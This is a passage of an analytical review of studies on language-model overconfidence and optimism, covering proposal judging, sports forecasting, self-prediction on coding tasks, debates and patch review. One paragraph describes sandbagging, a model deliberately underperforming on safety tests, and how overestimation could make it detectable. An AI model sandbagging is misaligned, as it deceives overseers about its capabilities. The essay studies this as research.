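Models look much more generous when they judge a plan. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on 1,099 machine-learning proposals. They reconstructed the proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, a major AI conference, leaving out the results. ICLR reviewers had scored each paper for soundness, roughly whether its methods could support its claims. Ho and colleagues used these scores to label 641 proposals as strong and 458 as weak, and dropped those with middling scores.

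On average, the models rated 91.8% of the strong proposals as sound, but also 74.0% of the weak ones. They rated about 84% of all proposals as sound, although only 58% were strong according to the reviewers' scores. Ho and colleagues call this a pervasive optimism bias.

A stricter prompt reversed the error. When instructed to rate a proposal as unsound unless the idea and experiments were clearly strong, the models approved only 19.9% of the weak proposals, but also only 36.1% of the strong ones. They were no better at telling strong proposals from weak ones, since the gap in approval rates was 18 percentage points with the first prompt and 16 with the second.

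A judge can approve too many proposals without being optimistic. Suppose it can't tell strong proposals from weak ones but correctly estimates that 58% are strong. If it must give each proposal a single label, it will make the fewest mistakes by calling them all strong, and so it will approve every weak one. Asking for the probability that each proposal is strong would distinguish this strategy from optimism.

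GPT-5.4, the strongest model on the standard prompt, showed no overall bias toward approving or rejecting proposals. It approved 35% of the weak proposals and 75% of the strong ones. Its overall approval rate was 58%, which matched the share of proposals that reviewers had rated strong. With the strict prompt, it rejected every proposal.

Together, the two science studies also suggest that whether a model leans optimistic or pessimistic depends on the task. GPT-4o approved 94.5% of the weak proposals but answered yes for only 19.0% of the real advances. Llama 3.3 leaned optimistic in both tests, approving 98.0% of the weak proposals.

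The models may disagree with reviewers partly because the reviewers saw complete papers with results, and some flaws may not be visible in a proposal. In a preliminary human evaluation, 84.6% of label checks supported the assigned label. Ho and colleagues also found that models whose training ended before the 2026 submissions approved 77.5% of the weak proposals from that year, so memory of published papers probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

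The models detect serious flaws. When the researchers inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 strong proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Its mistakes on the real proposals therefore probably involve subtler problems.

### Favourites and wrong picks at the World Cup

Sport provides many quick, clear results for testing forecasts. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four agents forecast all 104 matches, each about a day before kick-off. Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok searched the web and gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. They could also bet up to $100 of virtual money on each match.

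The four agents agreed on the most likely outcome in 92% of matches. Their picks were right 65% to 68% of the time, about as often as the betting market's. All four were underconfident, meaning their picks came true more often than their probabilities implied.

Part of this may have been luck. Favourites did unusually well. Those the market gave about a 62% chance of winning won 78% of the time. The agents' probabilities were close to the market's, so both looked too cautious. The same forecasts could have looked calibrated in a tournament with more upsets.

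Ding and colleagues report that all four agents were wrong about eight matches, and had backed the favourite every time. This count seems to cover only the knockout stage, since each agent got at least 33 matches wrong and they rarely disagreed. The shared errors don't show that the agents overrated favourites, because anyone who always picks the likeliest outcome will be wrong only when the favourite fails to win. The agents' probabilities were too low, whereas overrating favourites would have made them too high.

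Claude bet against the market's favourite in 58% of its bets and lost 24% of the money it staked on them. Although it was underconfident about its top picks, it may have been overconfident about its ability to find outcomes that the market had mispriced.

After each match, the agents received the score and labelled their own forecasts "correct", "partially correct" or "incorrect". Gemini labelled 86% of its wrong picks "incorrect", Grok 61%, Claude 49% and ChatGPT 36%. ChatGPT labelled 55% of its wrong picks "partially correct".

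The softer label is sometimes justified, because an agent that gave the actual result a 30% chance was not completely wrong. Claude also called only 68% of its right picks "correct", compared with 94% for Grok, so the labels partly reflect how readily each agent gives a definite verdict. None of this measures optimism, because a result that is good for one team is bad for the other.

### The best systems against expert forecasters

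By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as human experts. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with a record of exceptionally accurate forecasts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference in accuracy between several systems and the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

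In its reply, *Not So Fast*, the forecasting company Good Judgment, which works with superforecasters, objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. The institute acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned to collect new human forecasts in the fall of 2026.

A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids this objection because people and AI systems compete in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Their lead had been 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. Professionals still took the top four individual places. Many of the leading AI forecasters are specialised systems, and *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude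 are about six months behind them.

These rankings measure accuracy, not whether the leaders are too confident or too cautious. Other evidence on models' confidence is mixed. The KalshiBench models, from 2025, were overconfident, while the newer World Cup agents were underconfident. The agents could also search the web and see betting odds, so the difference may not be due to better models.

But accuracy does limit how optimistic a good forecaster can be. If a calibrated forecaster shifted every probability by an amount b, its average Brier score would get worse by b². A shift of 20 points would therefore add

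0.20² = 0.04.

The penalty is the same for a shift in either direction, so optimism would incur it on both good and bad outcomes. When superforecasters still led ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put their lead over the best models at 0.017. A system with 20 points of optimism could match superforecasters now only if it were much better in other ways, or if they were optimistic too.

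This argument is weaker for questions from prediction markets, because ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price. By August 2026, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. After accounting for the number of tests, Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that none had beaten the market price. A system can score well by staying close to that price, and its score is then weak evidence of its own leanings.

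The questions settled so far also tend to be short-term, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. A system might forecast next month's prices well and still be too optimistic about a railway due to open in five years.

### Sorting errors by good and bad outcomes

None of these studies sorts its errors by whether the outcome was desirable. Karkar and Chopra sort theirs by topic. When given no news, their four models were right 84% to 88% of the time on geopolitics and 40% to 56% on finance. Topic is a poor substitute for desirability because both topics include good and bad outcomes.

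The missing test would need people to label each outcome as good or bad before anyone scored the forecasts. For each group of questions, the error is the average stated probability minus the share of events that happened. Then

acquiescence bias = (error for good outcomes + error for bad outcomes) / 2

optimism = (error for good outcomes − error for bad outcomes) / 2.

If a model's probabilities were 12 points too high for good outcomes and 4 points too high for bad ones, it would have 8 points of acquiescence bias and 4 points of optimism. The good and bad outcomes should have similar base rates, so that random error affects them equally.

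Researchers could measure optimism with existing data, since Nel's full collection of 1,531 Kalshi questions is public. For a model with a Brier score of 0.20, they would need about 160 questions where "yes" is the good outcome and 160 where it is the bad one to estimate optimism to within roughly 5 percentage points. Many questions would be unsuitable because people disagree about which outcome is good, as in elections and sports.

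Forecasts of company earnings, start-up survival, the completion of building projects and experimental effect sizes would test optimism bias better, because most people agree on which outcome is desirable. Researchers could also compare a model's forecasts about other people's projects with its forecasts about its own work.

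## Predicting success before attempting a task

When a model forecasts its own work, few would dispute that success is the good outcome. Forecasting before starting also resembles the situation in which people show the planning fallacy. To test for optimism bias, an experimenter shows the model a task and asks for its chance of success. In a separate conversation, the model attempts the same task and a program checks the result. After many tasks, the experimenter can calculate how overconfident the model is.

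The model must give its estimate before solving the task, or it will be judging an answer it already has instead of predicting whether it will succeed. Reasoning models make this difficult because they can solve a short task in hidden reasoning before they write a percentage. Researchers can switch the reasoning off, though this tests a weaker version of the model, or use tasks that take many steps with tools.

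### Estimates on 1,140 Python tasks

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut tested models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families, with reasoning turned off, on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python programming tasks. The prompt told the model not to solve the problem, but warned that it might have to solve it later and that failing then would be a very costly mistake. If the warning had any effect, it should have lowered the models' estimates of success.

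Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would pass from tasks they would fail. Within the Claude family, models with greater general ability overestimated less and seemed to distinguish the tasks better, while the Llama and GPT families showed no trend with ability. Most Claude models distinguished the tasks less well than several Llama and GPT models, so the Claude family had more room to improve.

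Other ways of asking about difficulty give mixed results. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) had models rate the difficulty of graduate economics problems without solving them. The models recognised the hardest problems, but their ratings of the rest barely tracked their own success. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 38 kinds of task and found that ratings of effort and ability usually predicted failure better than ratings of confidence. The models gave most of those ratings after answering, but the paper reports that thinking about effort and ability beforehand helped too.

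### Nine contracts at even odds

In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in sequence. For each one, the model estimated its chance of success and chose whether to accept. A correct solution earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. The earlier contracts and their outcomes stayed in the conversation, so the model could learn from them.

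The researchers built the contracts from 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all had failed. Nine contracts, each either solvable or not, can form 2⁹ = 512 sequences, and every model went through all 512. Across these sequences, exactly half of the contracts at each position were solvable.

This design rules out the simplest version of the hard-easy effect, because noise alone cannot raise the average when the true rate is already 50%. Every model's estimates still averaged more than 50%, even on the ninth contract. The excess could come from acquiescence bias, because the models were never asked for the probability of failure.

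If p is the chance of success, the expected profit from accepting a contract is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1.

A contract with a stated 70% chance of success would therefore appear to have an expected profit of $0.40. If the true chance is 50%, the expected profit is zero. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, while one that predicted its successes perfectly would accept half and earn an average of $0.50 per offer.

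Overestimating the chance of success does more damage as failure becomes more expensive. If success earns $1 and failure costs $1, a model that succeeds half the time breaks even on average by accepting every contract, just as it would by declining them all. If failure costs $3 instead, the expected profit is 4p − 3, where p is the chance of success, so a contract is worth accepting only if p is above 75%. A model that put its chance at 80% would expect to make $0.20 per contract, but if its true chance were 50%, it would lose $1 on average.

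### Which models learned from failure

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or choices over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted only about half the contracts from the fifth onwards, and its profit rose. The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 improved their profits the most. The larger Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model, so general ability did not guarantee learning.

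Sonnet 3.5 earned more without getting better at distinguishing solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. It could already rank them to some extent, but ranking is of little use to a model that accepts nearly everything. A model that accepts only the half of its offers that it rates most likely to succeed, and succeeds on 70% of those, earns 0.5 × (2 × 0.7 − 1) = $0.20 per offer, even if all its stated probabilities are too high.

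A model whose average estimate stays above 50% may still have learned a reasonable amount. For example, a forecaster might start with experience equivalent to ten tasks, eight of which succeeded. After eight contracts with four failures, its record would be 12 successes in 18, so its estimate should be 67%. Nine contracts are too few to bring a well-founded estimate of 80% down to 50%. But this reasoning doesn't justify GPT-4.1's estimates, which barely moved.

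The instructions also helped by telling the model that accepting a contract and failing was a sign of overconfidence, and that it should be more judicious afterwards. Some of the Sonnet models' improvement may therefore come from following this advice well. A model also learned whether it could do a task only by accepting it, so it received less new evidence as it became more cautious.

### Were the choices rational?

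Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models chose approximately rationally given their estimates, and that the problem was the estimates. Their evidence is that each model accepted nearly all the contracts it rated above a cut-off percentage and declined nearly all those it rated below it. The researchers fitted a separate cut-off for each level of running profit.

This is good evidence for models that declined many contracts, but weaker evidence for a model that accepted almost all of them, because a cut-off near zero would match that model's choices whatever percentages it had stated.

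The researchers then used the cut-offs to infer how much each model valued money. If a model's cut-off is t, winning the next dollar must be worth (1 − t)/t times as much to it as keeping the last one. A cut-off of 70% gives 0.43. They report that every model preferred more money to less, as a rational agent would. But the formula gives a positive value for any cut-off between 0 and 100%, so the models could not have failed this part of the test.

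The cut-offs were above 50%, which the researchers interpret as risk aversion. A model with a cut-off of 70% turns down a contract it rates at 65%, even though the stated odds are in its favour. The cut-offs could be explained equally well if the model may have learned that tasks it rates at 65% succeed only about half the time, and adjusted its choices but not its estimates. This would explain why Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much further than its estimates.

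On either explanation, higher estimates made a model more likely to accept a task. An agent that is relied on to decide when to attempt a risky step is likely to attempt too many, unless it has learned to require a higher estimate before going ahead.

Overestimation could also interfere with sandbagging, a form of deception researchers worry about, in which a model deliberately scores below its true ability on a safety test. Suppose a model aims for 50 correct answers out of 100 and expects that it could get 80. It gives its best answer to 50 of those 80 questions and deliberately gets every other question wrong. If only 60 of its 80 best answers would have been right, it will score about 38. Barkan and colleagues expect errors of this kind to be large enough to detect in the models they tested, although better calibration would make sandbagging harder to detect this way.

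### Newer models

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) found that models still overestimate their chance of success on longer and harder tasks. It tested three models on tasks such as repairing software and configuring servers from a command line. Each model estimated its chance of success after seeing only the task description. One of the three, GLM-5.2, is among the strongest open-weight models on such tasks, and the other two are small enough to run on a consumer device.

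| Model | Success rate, easier benchmark | Overestimate (points) | Success rate, harder benchmark | Overestimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 13 | 62.3% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 22 | 31.5% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 38 | 21.6% | 41 |

GLM-5.2 succeeded on well over half the tasks in both benchmarks, so noise alone would have made its estimates too low, but they were too high. The models also gave lower estimates on the second benchmark, which was harder. Tmax-9B's success rate fell by about 24 points between the two, and its average estimate fell by about 22.

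Tmax-9B was built from Qwen3.5-9B, so comparing them hints at the effect of further training. On the easier benchmark, the average estimate, calculated by adding the overestimate to the success rate, was about 80% for Qwen and 77% for Tmax. Tmax was less overconfident mainly because it had become better at the tasks. If the extra training had made it more inclined to predict success, its estimates should have risen. This is only one pair of models, and the difference in their estimates is small.

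Suvarna and colleagues had each model attempt every task 32 times, which gives a good estimate of its true chance of success on each one. On a task that involved building an authentication service, GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen never did, although both had estimated an 88% chance. Qwen's estimate may have reflected how hard the task looked in general, without accounting for its own limitations. Qwen's estimate was more informative on another task, where it estimated 18% and succeeded once, while GLM-5.2 estimated 96% and succeeded 29 times.

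A much larger overestimate comes from research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After the researchers removed problems that were badly stated or already solved, 87 remained. The model's estimated chance of success averaged 61.7%, but it settled nine problems, or 10.3%.

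How the problems were chosen contributed to this gap. Among thousands of open conjectures, those a model rates above 50% will include many whose difficulty it has underestimated, even if its estimates are right on average overall. The rule also excluded any estimate below 50%, so a 10% success rate guaranteed a gap of about 40 points. The result shows that the model was far too optimistic about the problems it selected, but not how much it would overestimate its chances on problems someone else had picked.

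The ranking was still useful. The model settled four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more, compared with five of the other 70. Its AUROC was 0.71, but that figure is based on nine successes, and some of the conjectures had similar proofs.

Khaitan and colleagues report that the model often treated a plausible way of reducing a problem as a complete proof. It gave its highest estimate, 90%, to a conjecture about minimal surfaces, but its approach led to inequalities it could not prove. Students in the planning fallacy experiments similarly neglected obstacles. Mathematicians may do the same with open problems, but no human specialist gave estimates for these 87 problems for comparison.

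### Debates that need no grader

Debates can reveal overestimation without anyone deciding who won. Exactly one side wins each debate, so the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning must average 50% if the debaters are calibrated. Prasad and Nguyen (2025) tested ten models this way in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*, using 60 three-round debates on policy questions. After every speech, each model privately stated its chance of winning as a bet from 0 to 100.

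| Debate | Average after opening speech | Average after final speech |
|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
| Identical copies | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Identical copies, told the chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

By the end of the debates between different models, both sides put their chances of winning at 75% or more in 61.7% of cases. Each model gave its estimate after writing its latest speech but before seeing its opponent's, so Prasad and Nguyen go too far in calling this mathematically impossible. Two card players who each hold a strong hand can both reasonably expect to win. But their estimates can't average 83% over many games and be accurate, because only one player wins each game. The models' average estimates are therefore better evidence of overconfidence than the count of debates in which both sides were confident.

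The debates between identical copies are the most convincing evidence, because neither side could be the stronger debater. The prompt told the models that their opponent was equally capable, yet they began by estimating a 64% chance of winning and became more confident. When the prompt instead described the opponent as highly skilled, the average opening estimate was 63.9%. The estimate hardly changed with the opponent's described strength, so it looks more like a default answer than an assessment of the contest.

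When the prompt stated the 50% chance outright, the opening average fell to exactly 50%, much as the OptimismBench models repeated a probability given in the text. Estimates still rose by seven points during the debate. Models gave each estimate just after writing their own arguments, and may have given those arguments too much weight. The instructions also encouraged models to think of the bet as an amount of money, which could explain some of the high figures, since a bettor who is 60% sure might reasonably stake more than $60 out of $100.

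Prasad and Nguyen report that college debaters in an earlier study gave themselves an average chance of winning of about 65%. That is close to the models' average, but the debaters' estimates varied far more. They also note that the models' opening average of 73% is near the roughly 70% that people tend to mean by "probably" or "likely". If the models' figure comes from this usage, it reflects a habit of expression learned from people rather than optimism about debates.

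### People and models on the same questions

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between chatbots and people. In two of its five studies, both groups predicted American football results and Oscar winners, then estimated how many of their predictions would be right. ChatGPT was close to calibrated on football, expecting 67.1% of its predictions to be right when 66.4% were. Google's Bard expected 65.7% but got 56.7% right. For the Oscars, Gemini expected to be right in an average of 6.13 of nine categories, and its actual average was the same.

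In the other three studies, people and models estimated their scores before the main test and again afterwards. In one, they identified 20 quick sketches. In another, they answered 22 trivia questions by saying whether a number was higher or lower than a given value. In the third, they answered 30 similar questions about an unnamed university, based on data that wasn't available online. All of them did a few practice items first and were then told the right answers. The table gives average numbers of correct answers.

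| Test | Who | Predicted before | Actual | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
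| 30 university questions | People | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

Before the tests, people overestimated their scores a little on the sketches, more on the university questions, and not at all on the trivia. Most of the models overestimated in every test they took. Gemini's result on the sketches was the most extreme. It predicted that it would recognise ten out of 20, recognised fewer than one, and then estimated that it had recognised 14. *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's article for Carnegie Mellon University, quotes Cash comparing Gemini to a friend who claims to be great at pool but never makes a shot.

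People's estimates fell after each test, which made them more accurate on the sketches and perhaps on the university questions. On the trivia, people's estimates fell below the score expected from random guessing. ChatGPT and Gemini mostly became more confident after the tests, while Claude Haiku became less confident and more accurate both times. None of them had seen their results on the main test, so this is a different kind of learning from that in the contract experiment, where the models knew which solutions had failed. Oppenheimer suggests in Bittel's article that models might do better after thousands or millions of trials.

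The studies also give some evidence that models do not simply copy people's confidence. Cash and colleagues calculated how overconfident people and models were on each item. For the sketches, ChatGPT's overconfidence had a correlation of 0.91 with people's, but on the trivia questions no model's correlation with people was above 0.11. A model that had simply absorbed people's misplaced confidence should resemble them on trivia too. The strong correlation on sketches may arise because people and ChatGPT did poorly on the same drawings, which would make both overconfident about those drawings even if neither had learned it from the other.

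### Tasks that models nearly always pass

If the overestimate were entirely due to noise, models would underestimate themselves on easy tasks. They did in at least one large study, although they stated their confidence along with their answers instead of beforehand. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on questions ranging from science trivia to logic puzzles. Overall, the models were 88% confident and 79% correct. On the science questions and a reading test, where they did very well, all but the smallest model were consistently underconfident.

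The researchers also designed a test that varies only the difficulty. Each prompt gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the chance that the guess is right to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables give the true chance. For the one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%.

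These errors are asymmetrical, whereas noise that pulled every estimate equally towards 50% would make them symmetrical. A forecaster who gave 56% of the weight to the true chance and 44% to a default answer of 66% would produce almost exactly these two averages. Any two averages can be fitted this way, but the default of 66% illustrates how a model could overestimate its chances at even odds and still underestimate them on easy questions.

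Reasoning models mostly avoided overconfidence on the life-expectancy questions. Their average confidence was 53.5%, against a true chance of 54.2%, while the other models' average confidence was 66.5%, against a true chance of 52.8%. The reasoning models' confidence also followed the difficulty of the questions much more closely. A model that can reason about a question may be able to estimate the answer from what it knows about lifespans, but it has no comparable data on how often it fails at repairing software.

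Evidence on predictions made before an attempt is more limited. Claude Sonnet 3.5 underestimated its trivia score by about two questions out of 22. It answered only 73% of the questions correctly, so the test wasn't especially easy for it. However, all 100 runs used the same questions, which may have suited it. GPT-4o scored lower on the same trivia but predicted a higher score. GLM-5.2 slightly overestimated itself on the software task, which it completed in 29 of 32 attempts.

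Barkan and colleagues could examine easy tasks more directly by reporting the average estimate for the 271 Python tasks that all their original models solved. Any estimate below 100% on these tasks would count as too low, so the size of the shortfall matters. If a model averaged 95% on the solvable tasks and 80% on the impossible ones, most of its error would come from failing to recognise tasks beyond its ability. A model that averaged 70% and 60% would barely distinguish between the two groups.

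Recent models can also underestimate themselves after finishing a task. In *AgentTime* (2026), coding agents estimated their scores on hidden tests of programs they had written. Claude Opus 5 usually guessed too low, typically by more than 10 points, while GPT-5.6 Sol consistently guessed too high. But in *OWE-Bench* (2026), where models also gave their estimates after finishing the work, every model overestimated its average score, by 13 to 40 points.

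Most of these cases of underestimation involve Claude models, but Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 both overestimated themselves on Python tasks. The direction of the error therefore depends on the kind of task as well as the model. Developers train models on broadly similar human text, so the differences between Claude and GPT models on the same test probably come more from post-training, or from each model's knowledge of the subject, than from optimism in human writing.

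## Judging work in progress and finished work

In the main experiment on this question, Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to estimate their chance of success before, during and after the work. The estimates made afterwards were still far too high and did not separate successes from failures any better than the earlier ones, even though an agent that can see a finished solution has much more evidence than one that has only read the task.

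### Before and after the patch

The 100 tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of fixes and new features for real software projects. The required changes are large, averaging 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and separate agents running the same model made the estimates. The estimating agent could read the task description and the project's code before the work began. A reviewing agent could also read the patch (the finished set of code changes) afterward. Neither could run anything. The reviewer had no memory of writing the patch, so it was more like a colleague than the author.

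The table gives the average stated probability of success. The figures for estimates made before the work and for the bug-finding prompt (described below) are calculated from the paper's overconfidence scores.

| Model | Actual success | Before the work | After the work | After, told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
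| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Seeing the patch moved the averages for GPT and Claude by about three points, in opposite directions. Gemini's fell by 22 points, but it had started at 99%, which left almost no room to rate one task as riskier than another. A habit of pleasing graders would be expected to raise the averages after the work, and they did not generally rise. However, this is a weak test of that explanation because the reviewer was not submitting its own work.

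The next table shows discrimination, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper gives them.

| Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after, told to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

All three models were slightly better at telling their successes from their failures before the work than after it, despite having less information. The differences are not statistically significant, since each model had only 22 to 35 successes. Kaddour and colleagues find the consistency suggestive, but if seeing the patch made no difference, all three differences would still be in the same direction one time in four. The models also attempted the same tasks, which makes chance agreement more likely. The results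 support the weaker conclusion that reading the patch gave no clear benefit.

A task to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser shows how reading a patch could even make an estimate worse. Before work began, the estimating agent gave a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk, which was not knowing the exact name that Chromium, the underlying browser software, uses for the setting. The reviewer saw code that seemed to handle the new setting sensibly and gave 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a coherent patch anchors the reviewer on how plausible it looks and distracts it from what makes the task difficult. Jumps this large can't be typical, though, or the averages would have risen by much more.

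### Telling the reviewer to find bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the reviewer to look for problems, such as unhandled cases, before giving an estimate. In one task, from the book catalogue Open Library, a patch that also failed added an identifier to the list of fields that a search retrieves. The ordinary reviewer judged this sufficient and put the chance of success at 85%. The bug-finding reviewer found that later code would still leave the identifier out of the results, and put the chance at 25%.

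Across all the tasks, the prompt lowered the average estimate by 12 to 15 points and reduced calibration error for every model (from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT). But when estimates are far too high, simply subtracting 12 points from each one would also improve calibration. The prompt adds information only if it lowers the estimates for bad patches more than those for good ones.

The bug-finding review lowered GPT's estimates by 11 points on patches that passed and 12 on patches that failed, so a statistical correction could have achieved the same result without a second review. Gemini's estimates fell by 5 and 18 points, and Claude's by 8 and 16, as one would expect if the review was finding real faults. With so few successes, however, neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09). The bug-finding review also cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

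### Reviewers from late 2026

No one seems to have repeated the experiment directly on newer models, but Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested the reviewing part on ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. For each model, they collected 109 wrong implementations and paired each one with a correct implementation of the same request by the same model. Every model then reviewed all 2,180 implementations and accepted or rejected each one. On average, the verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

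The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. The three GPT models were much stricter, but mostly no better at telling wrong implementations from correct ones. GPT-6 Astra accepted only 40% of the wrong implementations, but it also rejected 58% of the correct ones. Opus 5.5 was best at telling them apart, accepting 77% of the wrong implementations and rejecting 8% of the correct ones.

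These reviewers could write and run tests, and did so in nearly every review, so the ban on running code in the earlier experiment probably isn't the main reason its reviewers did badly. The set was also hard because an author had already submitted each wrong implementation as finished, so a capable model had missed the mistakes at least once.

As with the research proposals, high acceptance rates don't prove optimism. The ten models completed 66% to 84% of the requests when they attempted them themselves, so a reviewer that expected a similar rate and couldn't tell good code from bad would do best to accept everything.

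### Own work and other models' work

If a model overestimates its work because the work is its own, it should overestimate another model's work less. Kaddour and colleagues tested this with 25 patches. The table gives the average estimates.

| Reviewer | GPT's patches | Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

GPT and Gemini both rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively. These ratings may reflect a real difference in quality, since on the full set of tasks 35% of GPT's patches succeeded, compared with 22% of Gemini's. On average, the two reviewers' estimates were 73% for their own patches and 71% for the other model's. Both reviewers' average estimates were well above the success rates for the other model's patches as well as their own, so self-favouring can't be the main cause of the overconfidence in this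 experiment.

The newer study found much stronger self-favouring, but only in some models. The three GPT reviewers accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong implementations but only 37% to 52% of other models'. They also rejected 14% to 34% of their own correct implementations, compared with 45% to 61% of other models'. Half of each model's implementations were correct, so differences in success rates can't explain the gap. Opus 5.5 showed a smaller gap, accepting 91% of its own wrong implementations and 75% of other models'. Four models showed no clear difference.

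Cuadron and Gupta had removed anything that identified the author, so this probably differs from the way some people are hopeful about their own work and critical of everyone else's. A likelier explanation is that a model reads an unclear request the same way when it reviews as when it writes, so it approves solutions that make the choices it would have made. It might also recognise its own style. Either would make self-review less reliable, but neither explains why Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 95% of wrong implementations in general.

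### Estimates during the work

Kaddour and colleagues gave a separate agent the record of a run still in progress and asked it how likely the run was to succeed.

| Model | 25% of steps | 50% | 75% | Finished patch | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

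A calibrated forecaster's average estimate has to match the success rate at every stage, so it should stay level. New evidence should raise the estimates for runs that will succeed and lower them for runs that will fail. Instead, confidence fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, and it fell about equally for successes and failures. Claude's estimates dropped a little more on the runs that succeeded (46 points) than on those that failed (38). Only Gemini's estimates became better at separating successes from failures as the runs progressed, with AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

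The averages rose again once the patch was finished, by 44 points in Claude's case. This may be because the reviewer of the finished patch did not see the record of how the agent had produced it, including errors and abandoned attempts. An agent reading an unfinished run may also have judged the code as it stood instead of forecasting the final result. Showing a reviewer the complete record together with the patch would help separate these explanations.

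The third experiment in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, after those on short Python tasks and contracts, found a different pattern. Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier benchmark of software fixes. Each model could use its tools up to 70 times, and it estimated its chance of success after every use and again after submitting.

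All ten models were overconfident. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models quickly grew confident on tasks they went on to complete, which at first improved their discrimination (how well their confidence separated successes from failures). They then slowly grew confident on the tasks they were failing, until their discrimination was worse than at the start. Several of them recovered some of that discrimination when asked to reflect on the submitted work. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, discriminated significantly better after the work than after their first step. The models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

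Several differences between the experiments could explain why confidence rose in one and fell in the other:

- **Who was judging.** Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a fresh copy that read the record. In the planning fallacy experiments, observers were likewise more pessimistic than the students themselves. Models in the debate experiment also grew more confident as they produced more arguments of their own.
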